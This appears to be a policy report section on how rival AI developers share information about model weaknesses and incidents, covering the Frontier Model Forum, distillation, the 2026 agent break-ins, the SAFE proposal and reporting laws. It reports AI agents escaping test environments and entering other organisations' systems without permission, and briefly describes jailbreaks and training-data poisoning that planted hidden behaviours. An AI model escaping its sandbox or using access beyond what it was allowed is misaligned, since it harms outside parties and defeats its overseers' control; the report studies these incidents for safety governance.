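In March 2025, all six members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), each a large AI developer, signed an agreement to share information in confidence about weaknesses, threats and dangerous capabilities in advanced AI models. They have since shared information under the agreement, but what the FMF has publicly described is mostly technical, such as collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards). There is no public evidence that any member has told the others how its own model went wrong.

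### From a mandate to a first report

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. The forum had a mandate from the start to build secure ways for companies and governments to share information about AI risks. According to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, FMF staff spent the year before the agreement was signed working out with members' experts and lawyers what it would cover and what legal protections it needed.

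In the meantime, the FMF took the easier step of briefing members on lessons from work that one of them had already published, including jailbreaks Anthropic had found and OpenAI's threat reports. It also put researchers at the member firms in touch with each other. A firm gives up almost nothing when its published work is passed on, but the exchange gives researchers at rival companies a reason to get to know each other.

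The FMF's record so far, set against the four dates used for other industries, looks like this:

| Step | Date | Months after founding |
|---|---|---|
| Founding | July 2023 | 0 |
| Written rules | March 2025 | 20 |
| Exchange of technical information | By February 2026 | At most 31 |
| Regular exchange of incident accounts | Not established | Unknown |

The 31 months are an upper limit, because the FMF first reported the results in February 2026, in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, but members may have begun sharing soon after they signed. It is also unclear whether the exchange was regular by February 2026. Even so, the FMF went from founding to signed rules in 20 months, much faster than airlines, which needed about ten years to agree on flight data.

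The agreement covers three kinds of information:

- vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that compromise a model's safety or security, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data;
- threats, meaning attempts to break into a model or manipulate it, including who is behind them and how they work;
- capabilities of concern, meaning abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make biological weapons, hacking, or acting autonomously.

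Capabilities are an unusual subject for a sharing group, because a developer that warns rivals about one also reveals how far it has got. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of a race, that knowledge changes how competitors behave.

The Frontier Model Forum lets recipients use shared information for nine purposes: detecting threats, training models more safely, preparing for incidents, evaluating models, improving safeguards, doing safety research, writing internal safety policies, monitoring for misuse, and finding weaknesses in their own systems. A developer could therefore train its model to refuse a jailbreak that worked on a competitor's model, but could not use news of a competitor's progress to plan a product launch.

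The FMF deliberately kept the scope narrow. It argues that a few well-defined risks bring together the teams working on them, and that a vague mandate produces a lot of information nobody can use. That is a reasonable lesson to draw from groups whose members post thousands of raw alerts. Because the scope is narrow, a low number of exchanges would not show that the agreement had failed.

The FMF said in its February report that it intended to pilot sharing with companies outside the group, starting with other developers of advanced AI. Three months later it was still describing a pilot among its six members, and it has not announced an outside participant. Adding outside companies would bring in more information, but the members would have to trust companies that took no part in drafting the agreement.

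Members have also used the agreement to produce shared tools, including test data and guidance for handling requests that could come from either a legitimate researcher or someone planning an attack. In November 2026 the FMF proposed a common severity scale for jailbreaks, which grades each one by how much capability it gives an attacker, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) compares the scale to CVSS, which security teams use to score software flaws. The scale could make sharing quicker, since a researcher who receives ten jailbreaks from a competitor needs to know which one to fix first.

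### What outsiders cannot see

The FMF has not published the number of items exchanged, the names of the firms that supplied them, or an example that an outsider could check. In May it said that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member firms, but it did not say what they were. So outsiders cannot tell whether all six firms contribute or whether one or two supply most of the items, as on the Luxembourg platform.

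The kind of material developers share matters more than the amount. Suppose Developer A finds a prompt that makes its chatbot explain how to grow a dangerous virus. A adds the prompt to the shared collection, and Developer B tests it on its own chatbot and blocks it the same afternoon. This helps B, but B doesn't learn whether any of A's users had already gotten the instructions, how long the prompt had worked, or why A's monitoring missed it. An account of the incident would include those details, whereas the prompt alone is like a malicious address, or perhaps an attack method.

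The agreement allows members to share such accounts. If an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with little supervision) escaped from a test environment, the incident would probably involve both a vulnerability and a capability of concern, and preparing for incidents is one of the nine permitted uses. But sharing is voluntary, there appears to be no quota like the Cyber Threat Alliance's, and a member could describe the vulnerability without mentioning the incident.

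FMF members may have told each other about their own failures without outsiders knowing, since the channel is confidential. FS-ISAC doesn't publish a count of its incident accounts either. However, the FMF has good reason to publicize its successes, and it could say in general terms, without embarrassing anyone, that members had discussed their own failures. It has instead mentioned vulnerabilities, jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. Incident accounts are probably rare or informal, but this is a guess based on what the FMF hasn't said.

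### Distillation as a test case

Adversarial distillation ought to be an easy subject for rivals to discuss. Developers often train smaller models on the outputs of their own larger ones, and they call it adversarial distillation when a competitor uses those outputs in violation of their terms of service. A developer whose model is copied has little to be ashamed of, the suspects are mostly Chinese companies outside the group, and the losses are large. US officials have put them at billions of dollars a year in profit, according to an unnamed person quoted in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, a Bloomberg story from April 2026. The banks in FS-ISAC first spoke openly with each other about a rather similar problem, the theft of their customers' passwords.

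Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through the FMF to detect distillation. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while the other two companies and the FMF declined to comment. Two months later, Chris Meserole, the FMF's director, seemed to give Congress a different account. He said antitrust law had forced a "fairly conservative approach" to even discussing how to identify distillation, and that the FMF had not discussed how to counter it at all (transcript in Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*).

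Apart from the headline, the two accounts mostly agree. Bloomberg's sources said that sharing remained limited because the companies were unsure what antitrust guidance allowed. The evidence suggests that FMF members exchanged some information that helps to detect distillation, that lawyers tightly restricted even this, and that nobody used the FMF to plan a joint defence.

Bloomberg's account still differs from Meserole's in describing the companies as trying to work out who was responsible and stop them from succeeding, which sounds like countering distillation. Its sources may have been describing what the companies hoped to do, or the companies may have talked outside the FMF, since Meserole was speaking only for his own organisation. He was under oath and in a position to know, so his account is the better evidence of what happened inside it.

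Meserole had a reason to emphasise the legal obstacle, since the FMF's members would benefit from clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law. He asked for that guidance in *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), adding that guidance on distillation would be especially valuable. However, he also promised in the testimony not to advocate particular policies, and the FMF has a rule against lobbying.

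The line between identifying distillation and countering it makes some legal sense. Suppose Developer A notices 2,000 new accounts sending it similar questions around the clock from a few linked addresses. Giving those addresses to Developer B is much like Bank A sharing an intruder's address. But if the two developers agree to close every account linked to a particular company, or to hide more of their models' reasoning from all customers, they are deciding together whom to serve and on what terms. The caution about identification is harder to justify, although the suspicious addresses, unlike the bank intruder's, belong to customers who may be paying.

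While the FMF's lawyers deliberated, the companies went public or acted alone. In February 2026 Anthropic named three Chinese developers (DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax) that it said had distilled its model, and OpenAI sent Congress a memo about DeepSeek. Google has described a rise in distillation attempts in a blog post. Sandra Joyce, who runs Google's threat intelligence group, told the June hearing that Google had taken down a network called IPIDEA in January. More than 500 groups had used it to disguise where their traffic came from, some of them for distillation. Meserole pointed out that the information needed to counter distillation is spread across many companies, so six developers might not be able to solve the problem even with their lawyers' approval.

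The firms' hesitancy to act together against distillation, a threat they share, does not show that they will never discuss their own mistakes. Any joint response to distillation affects customers and competition, so antitrust is a greater obstacle there than it would be to sharing an account of a failed test environment. If antitrust is what held the members back, they should find incident accounts easier to share, and if they find them harder, something else is stopping them.

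### Which channels developers used for the 2026 incidents

A better test came in the summer of 2026, when several developers learned that their AI agents had entered other organisations' systems. Every company that tests such agents had an urgent interest in knowing how this had happened. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a paper from the AI governance research institute GovAI, lists how the public found out. Developers announced some incidents themselves, and government evaluators, independent researchers and companies that the agents had breached revealed the rest.

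| Channel | How it served in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Public statements | OpenAI went first in July; Anthropic, Meta and Google followed with incidents of their own |
| Affected parties | Some breached companies disclosed what had happened to them |
| Governments | OpenAI notified EU authorities about one breach; Australia's prime minister announced another |
| Evaluators and researchers | Government testers and independent researchers revealed further cases |
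| The FMF | No public sign that anyone used it |

Other developers may have received a private warning first, but neither they nor the FMF has mentioned one. They would have had a reason to mention it, because a warning that let a competitor fix the same flaw before July would have been good publicity for the agreement.

Legal duties explain only part of this openness. OpenAI's first disclosure concerned a breach involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. OpenAI reported the breach to the European authorities, but officials in California said it did not meet the state's threshold for a mandatory report. OpenAI therefore published more than California law required.

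This is nearly the reverse of the usual pattern. Banks spent years exchanging anonymous technical details before some of them would discuss a failure in a private meeting. AI developers have described their own failures publicly and under their own names, while their confidential channel, as far as outsiders can see, has produced only technical material. One explanation is that they had little choice, because when an agent breaks into another company, someone outside the developer can find the evidence and talk about it, which makes silence risky. The first announcement probably also made later ones easier, since the developers that followed were not alone in admitting to an escaped agent. By September, four had done so.

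If that explanation is right, confidential sharing matters most for incidents with no outside victim, and there seem to be many of these. The law firm Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents in which agents had gone beyond what independent evaluators considered acceptable. Some may be trivial, such as an agent that opened a file it didn't need. Still, the public accounts cover a tiny fraction of these incidents, and a rival has no way of discovering the rest.

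Public posts also have to satisfy customers, investors and lawyers, and they can't include details that would help an attacker. GovAI says the investigations that followed some of the incidents were useful but too limited, and left important questions unanswered. A confidential account could fill some of those gaps. But a public post reaches every developer at once, including those the FMF hasn't yet admitted as members.

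In June an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal for Australian health statistics. The prime minister made the incident public on 23 September. The Australian government called OpenAI's disclosure inadequate and ordered a rapid review, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). The review recommended that the government consider compulsory reports with deadlines and explore protections for those who report incidents and near misses.

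The government accepted the recommendations in November and announced plans for compulsory notification. But Piper Alderman, an Australian law firm, noted that the announcement set no limit on how officials could use the reports. The FAA had to promise such a limit before airlines would speak freely in front of it.

### The SAFE proposal

In August 2026 a different set of companies, the Open Secure AI Alliance, proposed a channel designed for incidents of this kind. The alliance was a week old and had more than 120 members, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). The proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) would collect confidential accounts of AI security incidents and near misses, look for recurring failures, and recommend ways to prevent them. Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat led the drafting,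 and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, published the draft for comment on 4 August.

Members would have to report any incident in which an AI system enters somebody else's system without permission, exposes confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects it has no right to. They would also have to report certain near misses. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* quotes a rule that would require a company to report an incident even if its model or staff believed the environment was simulated.

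The draft sets these deadlines:

| When | What the member does |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notifies the organisations affected |
| Within 72 hours | Tells customers about a credible exposure of their data |
| Within four business days | Sends SAFE a first, confidential report |
| Within 30 days | Publishes a preliminary factual report, where appropriate |
| Within 90 days | Gives an update on repairs |

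Suppose one of Developer A's agents escapes a test on a Monday and reads another company's files. If A notices that day, SAFE would have a confidential report by Friday, and the public might have a basic account a month later. Meanwhile, A would have to preserve the agent's instructions, the record of its actions, and the passwords and permissions it used. Justin Boitano, a vice president at Nvidia, compared the software that surrounds an agent to an aircraft's flight recorder because it logs everything the agent does.

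The FMF has warned that deadlines set as if the investigation were already finished produce unreliable reports. SAFE's staged reporting avoids much of this problem, because the first report can be short and the explanation can come later. Four days may still be tight for a company that has only just noticed strange entries in its logs.

SAFE is modelled on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, but it changes the features that made pilots willing to report. It would take reports from companies rather than individuals, and a public account within 30 days would often reveal which company was involved. Axios reports that SAFE offers no safe harbour, meaning legal protection for companies that disclose damaging details. Without that protection, a plaintiff's lawyer could use the public account against the company.

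Its supporters expect the security industry's existing habit of sharing to be enough. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback". But a company can agree with a draft without going on to share anything. The Swiss security managers approved of sharing almost unanimously, yet shared much less than that approval would suggest.

The alliance's bigger weakness at launch was its membership. OpenAI and Anthropic did not belong, Cybersecurity Dive reported, although incidents at those two companies had prompted the proposal. Many of the drafters sell security products, chips or software to companies that use AI, and Hugging Face was one of the victims. They have a strong interest in learning what went wrong and, for now, less of their own to disclose. That month, OpenAI signed a separate appeal from more than 130 companies for a coordinated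 response to AI security threats, according to Telecompaper's *OpenAI signs up 130+ partners for call for action on AI security*.

The FMF includes most of the developers whose agents escaped, but it doesn't appear to expect them to explain how the escapes happened. SAFE does, but it started without OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the most important companies. The simplest solution would be for those two to join SAFE, or for the FMF to adopt some of SAFE's rules. As of early December 2026, SAFE still appears to be a draft, with no public sign of a final version or a first report. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes it as the start of a discussion, so still being under discussion after four months doesn't mean it has failed.

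### What the US government has offered

The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan called for an information-sharing centre for AI security, the AI-ISAC. A separate private body uses the same name. The government's centre would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than a sector. AI companies would probably use it to exchange information about threats and to brief the government, which could then warn hospitals, power companies and others. Cybersecurity Dive reported that Nick Andersen, a senior official at CISA, said a draft plan was going through the agencies but there was no timeline. He spoke before July 2026, when the government still had no replacement for its old advisory council.

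Andersen wanted to take the time to get the centre right, so that AI companies would not later set up "a separate, parallel group". American telecoms companies founded such a group, C2 ISAC, in May 2026 because of their experience with a centre inside the government. AI developers set up their own group before the centre. Meserole advised Congress to strengthen existing channels instead of creating new ones, arguing that trusted relationships take time to build. The advice is sensible, but it also favours the FMF.

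CISA's position has become less certain since then. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, found in November that the agency was missing from public discussion of the administration's main AI group. Experts told him this could hamper work with the companies that run critical infrastructure. There is still no public sign that the AI-ISAC has opened.

Gold Eagle, the Treasury clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, has moved faster. It appears to be the group the White House announced in July, a month after President Trump ordered its creation. The Straits Times' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says* reports that the group brings AI developers together with providers of essential services. They share the flaws that advanced AI finds in software, so that two companies don't both work on the same one.

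Gold Eagle's work is useful, but it doesn't require developers to reveal much about their own failures. A company that reports a flaw its model found in a hospital's software is disclosing a weakness that the hospital, not the company, has reason to hide, and it is also showing off its model. Gold Eagle may help developers' security staff get to know each other, as joint exercises did at IT-ISAC, but we shouldn't count its reports as incident sharing between AI developers.

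### Talks, an accord and further promises

On 15 September 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, told reporters in Washington a little more about the company's talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. He cited airlines as an example of competitors that help each other on safety, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). The other two companies did not immediately comment, and Lehane did not describe anything the three had exchanged.

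The talks were several weeks old by then, so they probably began after OpenAI's first disclosure in July, which suggests that the incidents had some influence. As with the banks in 2012, a crisis may have moved firms that already knew each other to act. Lehane's view that the talks needed no antitrust waiver also departs from Meserole's caution in June. The two men were discussing different things, since general safety work doesn't involve deciding which customers to cut off, but the change still suggests that a company's view of its legal risk can shift when its executives badly want to talk.

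Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the same three companies planned their own standards body without government oversight. The body's standards would cover how developers report safety incidents, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. The story relies on unnamed sources, and the companies have not confirmed it on their own websites, so it is best left out of the record until they do.

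President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (also known as SpaceXAI). "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI in general. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists four layers of control that each company should have: internal monitoring, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices for safety.

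Those terms don't require one company to tell another about an incident. The accord has no penalties and doesn't specify who chooses the auditors (NDTV Profit, *Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement, List Four Steps On Frontier Responsibilities*, 2026). Its signatories also differ from the FMF's members. Nvidia and xAI signed although they aren't in the FMF, and two FMF members, Microsoft and Amazon, did not sign.

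The regular meetings may matter more than the controls. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* suggests that the accord's line on meetings could serve as the antitrust waiver that Anthropic's chief executive had asked for. It would be awkward for the Justice Department to prosecute companies for holding meetings that the president had publicly endorsed. However, a voluntary accord doesn't change antitrust law, and it can't stop customers from suing, as subscribers to four AI services had already done.

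On 28 October Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a small international pilot for reporting AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*. Participants would first agree on common categories of incident and then on how to exchange information securely. Wong pointed out that businesses and governments using AI also see failures and near misses, which developers may never hear about.

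In November ten AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and France's Mistral, joined six governments in a "Paris call for AI safety and security". The companies promised to give early warning when their systems go wrong, which is closer to incident sharing than anything in the White House accord. Google and Meta have not signed, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. It is not yet clear how anyone would enforce the promise.

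## Can rival AI developers follow the same path?

Banks, airlines and utilities have shared information about their own failures, in confidence, with others in their industry. Whether AI developers will do the same when their models go wrong depends partly on how closely they resemble those firms.

### What AI developers have in their favour

There are only a few leading AI developers, and *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that they hold much of the knowledge needed to secure advanced AI. Half a dozen security chiefs can get to know each other personally, which ENISA's experts thought mattered most. But a small group also makes it harder to stay anonymous. When FS-ISAC had 17 members, it received very little information, and a victim was hard to disguise. If an unnamed AI developer reports that its agent escaped through a previously unknown flaw, the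 other five may guess who it was from the agent's skill alone. Many banks started with anonymous submissions, but AI developers can't easily do that, so they would have to trust each other sooner.

Their models also share weaknesses, partly because developers train them on much of the same public text. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on that code, and users could then get past the model's safeguards, according to Banerjee and Aarne (2026) in *AI Integrity*. They also cite an experiment in which 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in models of very different sizes. A developer that found such documents could tell the others what to delete and would have little to be embarrassed about.

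A list of poisoned documents is similar to a list of malicious addresses. Weaknesses in how developers test their models are harder to compare across companies. Agents from four companies got into outside systems in 2026, which suggests a common problem, but a fix that works in one company's test environment may be useless in another's.

Developers have a common interest in defending against outside attackers, since foreign intelligence services have reason to steal or sabotage any leading model. In 2012, American banks shared defences within days because the same attackers were moving from bank to bank. But when a model breaks out of a test on its own, developers have no common attacker to defend against. The FMF's caution about distillation also suggests that a common attacker may not be enough to get developers to share information.

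The existing agreement gives developers a head start of uncertain size. The FMF is about 40 months old. America's nuclear operators were exchanging incident accounts within three years of founding their institute, so by that standard the FMF is already late. At FS-ISAC's pace of six to twelve years, FMF members would begin exchanging accounts regularly between 2029 and 2035. The lack of any sign of such exchanges so far is therefore weak evidence about whether the FMF will succeed.

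Rivals in other industries share confidential incident information, so competition doesn't rule it out. But the industries that moved fastest did so after a frightening accident, when firms believed that one firm's accident would hurt them all and had less to fear from admitting failures to their regulators. None of the agent break-ins is known to have killed anyone, and no US agency has promised AI developers, as the FAA promised airlines, that it won't use their admissions against them. Court cases may be starting to convince AI developers that one firm's failure would hurt them all.

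### How security experts ranked sharing

Gekker and colleagues, most of them from the security company Irregular and the research institute RAND, ranked what the field should do first. "Information and incident sharing" came second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness. This is an endorsement of the kind of group this report describes, but the ranking method makes it weaker than it sounds.

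The researchers interviewed five experts and drew up a list of 60 possible projects. They then held a workshop with 14 people, seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society, who added ideas and rated each project's importance from 1 to 5. The researchers converted those ratings to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so a top rating counted ten times as much as the one below it. Seven more experts estimated how much effort each project would take, and two researchers counted the serious efforts already under way. The final calculation was:

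cost-effectiveness = average importance / (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The sharing item combines three proposals that the experts had scored separately:

| Proposal | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Governments give developers intelligence about threats | 46.75 (2nd) | 0.14 |
| Industry and government get a better way to share, such as an AI-ISAC | 37.89 (7th) | 0.08 |
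| Experts recommend protocols for sharing AI security incidents | 32.50 | 0.59 (7th) |

The second place belongs to a proposal under which officials brief companies, and no developer has to disclose anything. The AI-ISAC came seventh on its own. (The protocols rose from seventh to sixth in the final list because a higher-placed project appears only under importance.)

The gap between second and seventh place is also small. If all 14 experts rated a project, one expert raising a rating from 4 to 5 would add more than six points to its average, so one or two experts could have closed a nine-point gap. The experts also disagreed more about the AI-ISAC than about government intelligence.

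The proposals differ more clearly in cost-effectiveness. The published scores imply that the combination of effort and existing work counted eight or nine times as heavily against a new sharing body as against writing a protocol. That seems right, since a few people can write a protocol in months, while a sharing body needs members, staff, money and lawyers.

Irregular sells security testing to AI developers and disclosed that several of the agenda's recommendations could help its business, though its examples did not include information sharing. The bigger limitation is that the scores reflect what specialists would like to see, and the Swiss survey showed that this can differ greatly from what people do.

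### What makes AI harder

An AI developer's account of an incident might reveal what an unreleased model can do or how the developer trained it, whereas a bank's account doesn't normally help a rival improve its business. Suppose Developer A's agent escaped because its training had rewarded finishing the task by almost any means. To learn from the incident, Developer B would need to know how A had set up those rewards, and B's product team would also find those details useful.

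If competitors will have similar models in six months, A would give away much less by waiting until then to share its account. Von Hippel's aerospace engineers also withheld information only for a time. But B might suffer the same escape in the meantime. A could send a short warning about the flaw at once and explain the training later, much as the SAFE proposal separates a first report from a fuller one.

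A second difficulty is that the fault lies in the developer's own product. A bank can blame a thief, but a developer whose agent breaks into another company is responsible for having built the agent. According to AI Central's *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?*, a commentator's newsletter, OpenAI had deliberately switched off safety systems for the test during which Hugging Face was breached. The agents exploited an unknown flaw in OpenAI's internal network software and operated inside Hugging Face's systems for three days. An honest account would have to explain who decided to switch off the safeguards and why nobody noticed the breach sooner.

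Airlines and chemical companies admit their own faults, so this obstacle can be overcome. AI developers have also admitted several of theirs in public. According to the newsletter, the audits and reporting rules proposed since the breach fail to cover how developers isolate their tests or manage flaws in their own infrastructure. Engineers at rival companies could usefully discuss those subjects, and would probably give up little competitive advantage by doing so, since few customers choose a chatbot for the quality of its test environment.

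Developers may also see little point in returning favours if they expect the competition to end soon. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, urges California to prepare for the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research. A company that expects to reach that point before its rivals may doubt that their goodwill will matter in five years.

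The worked example from the economic models can show how much this matters. Suppose two otherwise perfectly patient firms can exchange one item each quarter, and each gains 10 from the other's disclosure. The table gives the shortest time they must expect their rivalry to last, on average, for honesty to pay:

| Cost of disclosing | One hidden incident in five comes to light | Every hidden incident comes to light |
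|---|---|---|
| 1 (an indicator) | 5 months | 3 months |
| 4 | 13 months | 5 months |
| 8 (an incident account) | 5 years | 15 months |

The inputs are invented, so the pattern matters more than the dates. Short horizons hardly affect the exchange of indicators but can prevent the exchange of incident accounts. Better detection helps a lot, because a firm that expects rivals to find out anyway gains less by staying silent. If developers brought accounts to the same meeting, one that brought nothing would stand out. OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of incidents, so neither could plausibly claim to have nothing to bring.

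Models also change faster than trust grows. Gekker and colleagues warn that a newly discovered vulnerability may be irrelevant within months, which they see as a reason to share faster. If trust takes years to build, as it did at FS-ISAC, this is a serious problem for sharing jailbreaks, but less so for sharing accounts of procedures. Companies replace their models more often than they change how they approve risky tests, and a researcher who kept a confidence about last year's model is still trustworthy when this year's comes out. That advantage disappears if researchers move between companies as often as models change.

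Finally, some important developers are outside the FMF, whose six members don't include xAI, Mistral or any Chinese company. The FMF says it wants to add other developers, and C2 ISAC's eight founders show that a partial group can be a reasonable start. Chinese developers are a harder case, because FMF members believe several of them are responsible for distillation and could hardly discuss countermeasures in front of them. Yet a dangerous failure at a Chinese developer could harm people anywhere. FMF members would therefore have to share lessons about preventing such failures with these companies some other way, probably by publishing them.

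### What a plaintiff could obtain

On 12 November 2026 the Alliance for Secure AI, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Irreplaceable Education Fund sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The four nonprofits allege that the companies knowingly created technology that poses catastrophic risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*.

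Nonprofit groups are asking a court to stop five AI companies from developing more advanced models. Their main legal ground is California's law against unfair business practices, and they also say the companies have created a public nuisance, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building new* cites the Associated Press as reporting that the complaint also accuses the companies of interfering with people's use of their own property, including computers.

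The plaintiffs could probably obtain an account that one developer had given another in confidence if the case got far enough, although no court has ruled on the question for AI incidents. In American civil cases, each side can generally demand relevant documents from the other. A confidentiality agreement between two companies doesn't prevent this, though a judge can order the plaintiffs to keep a document from the public. A company usually gives up legal privilege over a document by showing it to an outsider. An exception covers parties working together on a shared legal matter, but an engineer's explanation of a failed test environment would rarely qualify.

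Four of the five defendants belong to the FMF, so an account that one of them circulated could end up in all four companies' files. But a judge might dismiss the case before anyone has to hand over documents.

Sharing adds less to this risk than a cautious lawyer might suggest, because the plaintiffs could also demand the developer's own logs, emails and internal investigation. It does add a clear summary of exactly what went wrong. Sharing also creates a legal risk for the companies that receive the summary. The complaint relies heavily on what the developers knew, and CBS News quotes its claim that they know of no reliable way to control their systems. If Developer B reads A's warning, does nothing and then has the same accident, it can't say that nobody could have foreseen it. B's lawyers may therefore prefer that it not receive the warning. Acting on the warning would be better, but that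 takes staff and may delay a product.

The lawsuit also gives developers a reason to care about each other's failures. Hindustan Times reports that the suit describes incidents in which models escaped from tests and attacked government websites, and the plaintiffs want an order that would bind all five defendants. If a judge granted the order, one company's carelessness could stop work at the others. A similar fear seems to have driven America's nuclear utilities to cooperate.

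Developers don't share every legal risk, though. In June, Florida sued only OpenAI, and in September it asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. In October, eight other states also sued only OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. A developer that sees a competitor face such cases alone may hope to benefit from the competitor's trouble, and it will notice how damaging an admission could be.

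### Whether mandatory reporting would help

AI developers must report some incidents to governments whether or not they tell each other. The main rules for advanced models in the United States and Europe are:

| Rule | Applies from | Deadline | What developers must report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Mainly death or injury after a loss of control or theft of model weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some deception by a model |
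| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Much the same |
| The EU's AI Act | August 2025 | Without undue delay | Serious incidents, such as grave harm to health or property, or disruption of critical infrastructure |

The 24-hour reports go to the police or another suitable authority. A voluntary code of practice accompanying the EU's AI Act sets more exact deadlines, including five days to report a serious cyber security breach involving a model.

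The American definitions set a high threshold. In New York, a "catastrophic risk" must threaten more than 50 people with death or serious injury, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Wiley Rein, 2026) says that the state aligned some key definitions with California's. In the Hugging Face breach, an agent operated inside another company's systems for days, but nobody was hurt. This is presumably why California decided that the breach fell below its threshold, as *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported.

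California and New York can both fine large developers up to $1 million for failing to report, and New York can fine them up to $3 million for later violations. Private citizens can't sue over a breach of California's reporting duty, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), and they can't sue in New York either. New York's attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. Illinois will require independent audits as well as incident reports from the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

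A legal duty to report incidents to the state could make sharing safer in two ways. A developer that has already told the state about an incident gives away less by telling its rivals, which helped America's nuclear operators. The duty also makes hiding an incident riskier, and in the worked example better detection cut the necessary horizon for incident accounts from five years to 15 months. But this second effect depends on enforcement. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the AI policy advocacy group ARI, objects that California has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

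The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) warns of the opposite danger. It says firms will tell a forum less if taking part exposes them to reporting duties, and argues that broad definitions would overwhelm officials with minor reports and hide the serious ones. Under New York's 72-hour deadline, sharing could trigger such a duty. Suppose company B reads company A's account of an incident on Monday, searches its own logs and finds the same failure that afternoon. The 72 hours start when B has facts that support a reasonable belief that a critical incident has occurred, so B would have to report by Thursday. If B had not read the account, it might never have searched its logs and found the failure.

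That scenario is unlikely under the present laws, because B would rarely discover a death or injury this way. The American rules are too narrow to discourage much sharing or to make much of it safer. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* describes this restraint as a strength, because it lets lawmakers respond to demonstrated risks. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, who also support the California law, want the state to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. They expect models to exploit unknown flaws or enter outside databases more often.

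The two sides may disagree less than they seem to, because a trigger can cover more incidents and still be precise. In August 2026 OpenAI, an FMF member, asked California to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. A reporting rule with the same wording would probably have covered the Hugging Face incident without requiring developers to report every odd output.

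What happens to a report after it is filed matters as much as what triggers it. California exempts incident reports from public records requests, according to the statute on Counsel Stack, and so does New York, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), so journalists can't use such requests to get them. But California's officials may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, and the reporting section does not prevent their use in a lawsuit. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that states could exchange confidential safety reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. This would save developers some paperwork if states then accepted each other's reports, but developers would have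 to assume that many more officials might read what they wrote.

Developers may learn something from each other through state reports. California must publish anonymised, combined information about critical incidents each year, and California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first report as due on 1 January 2027. New York's first report is due a year later. California's report may contain little because the bar for reporting incidents is so high, and it must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or security.

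### Four possible designs

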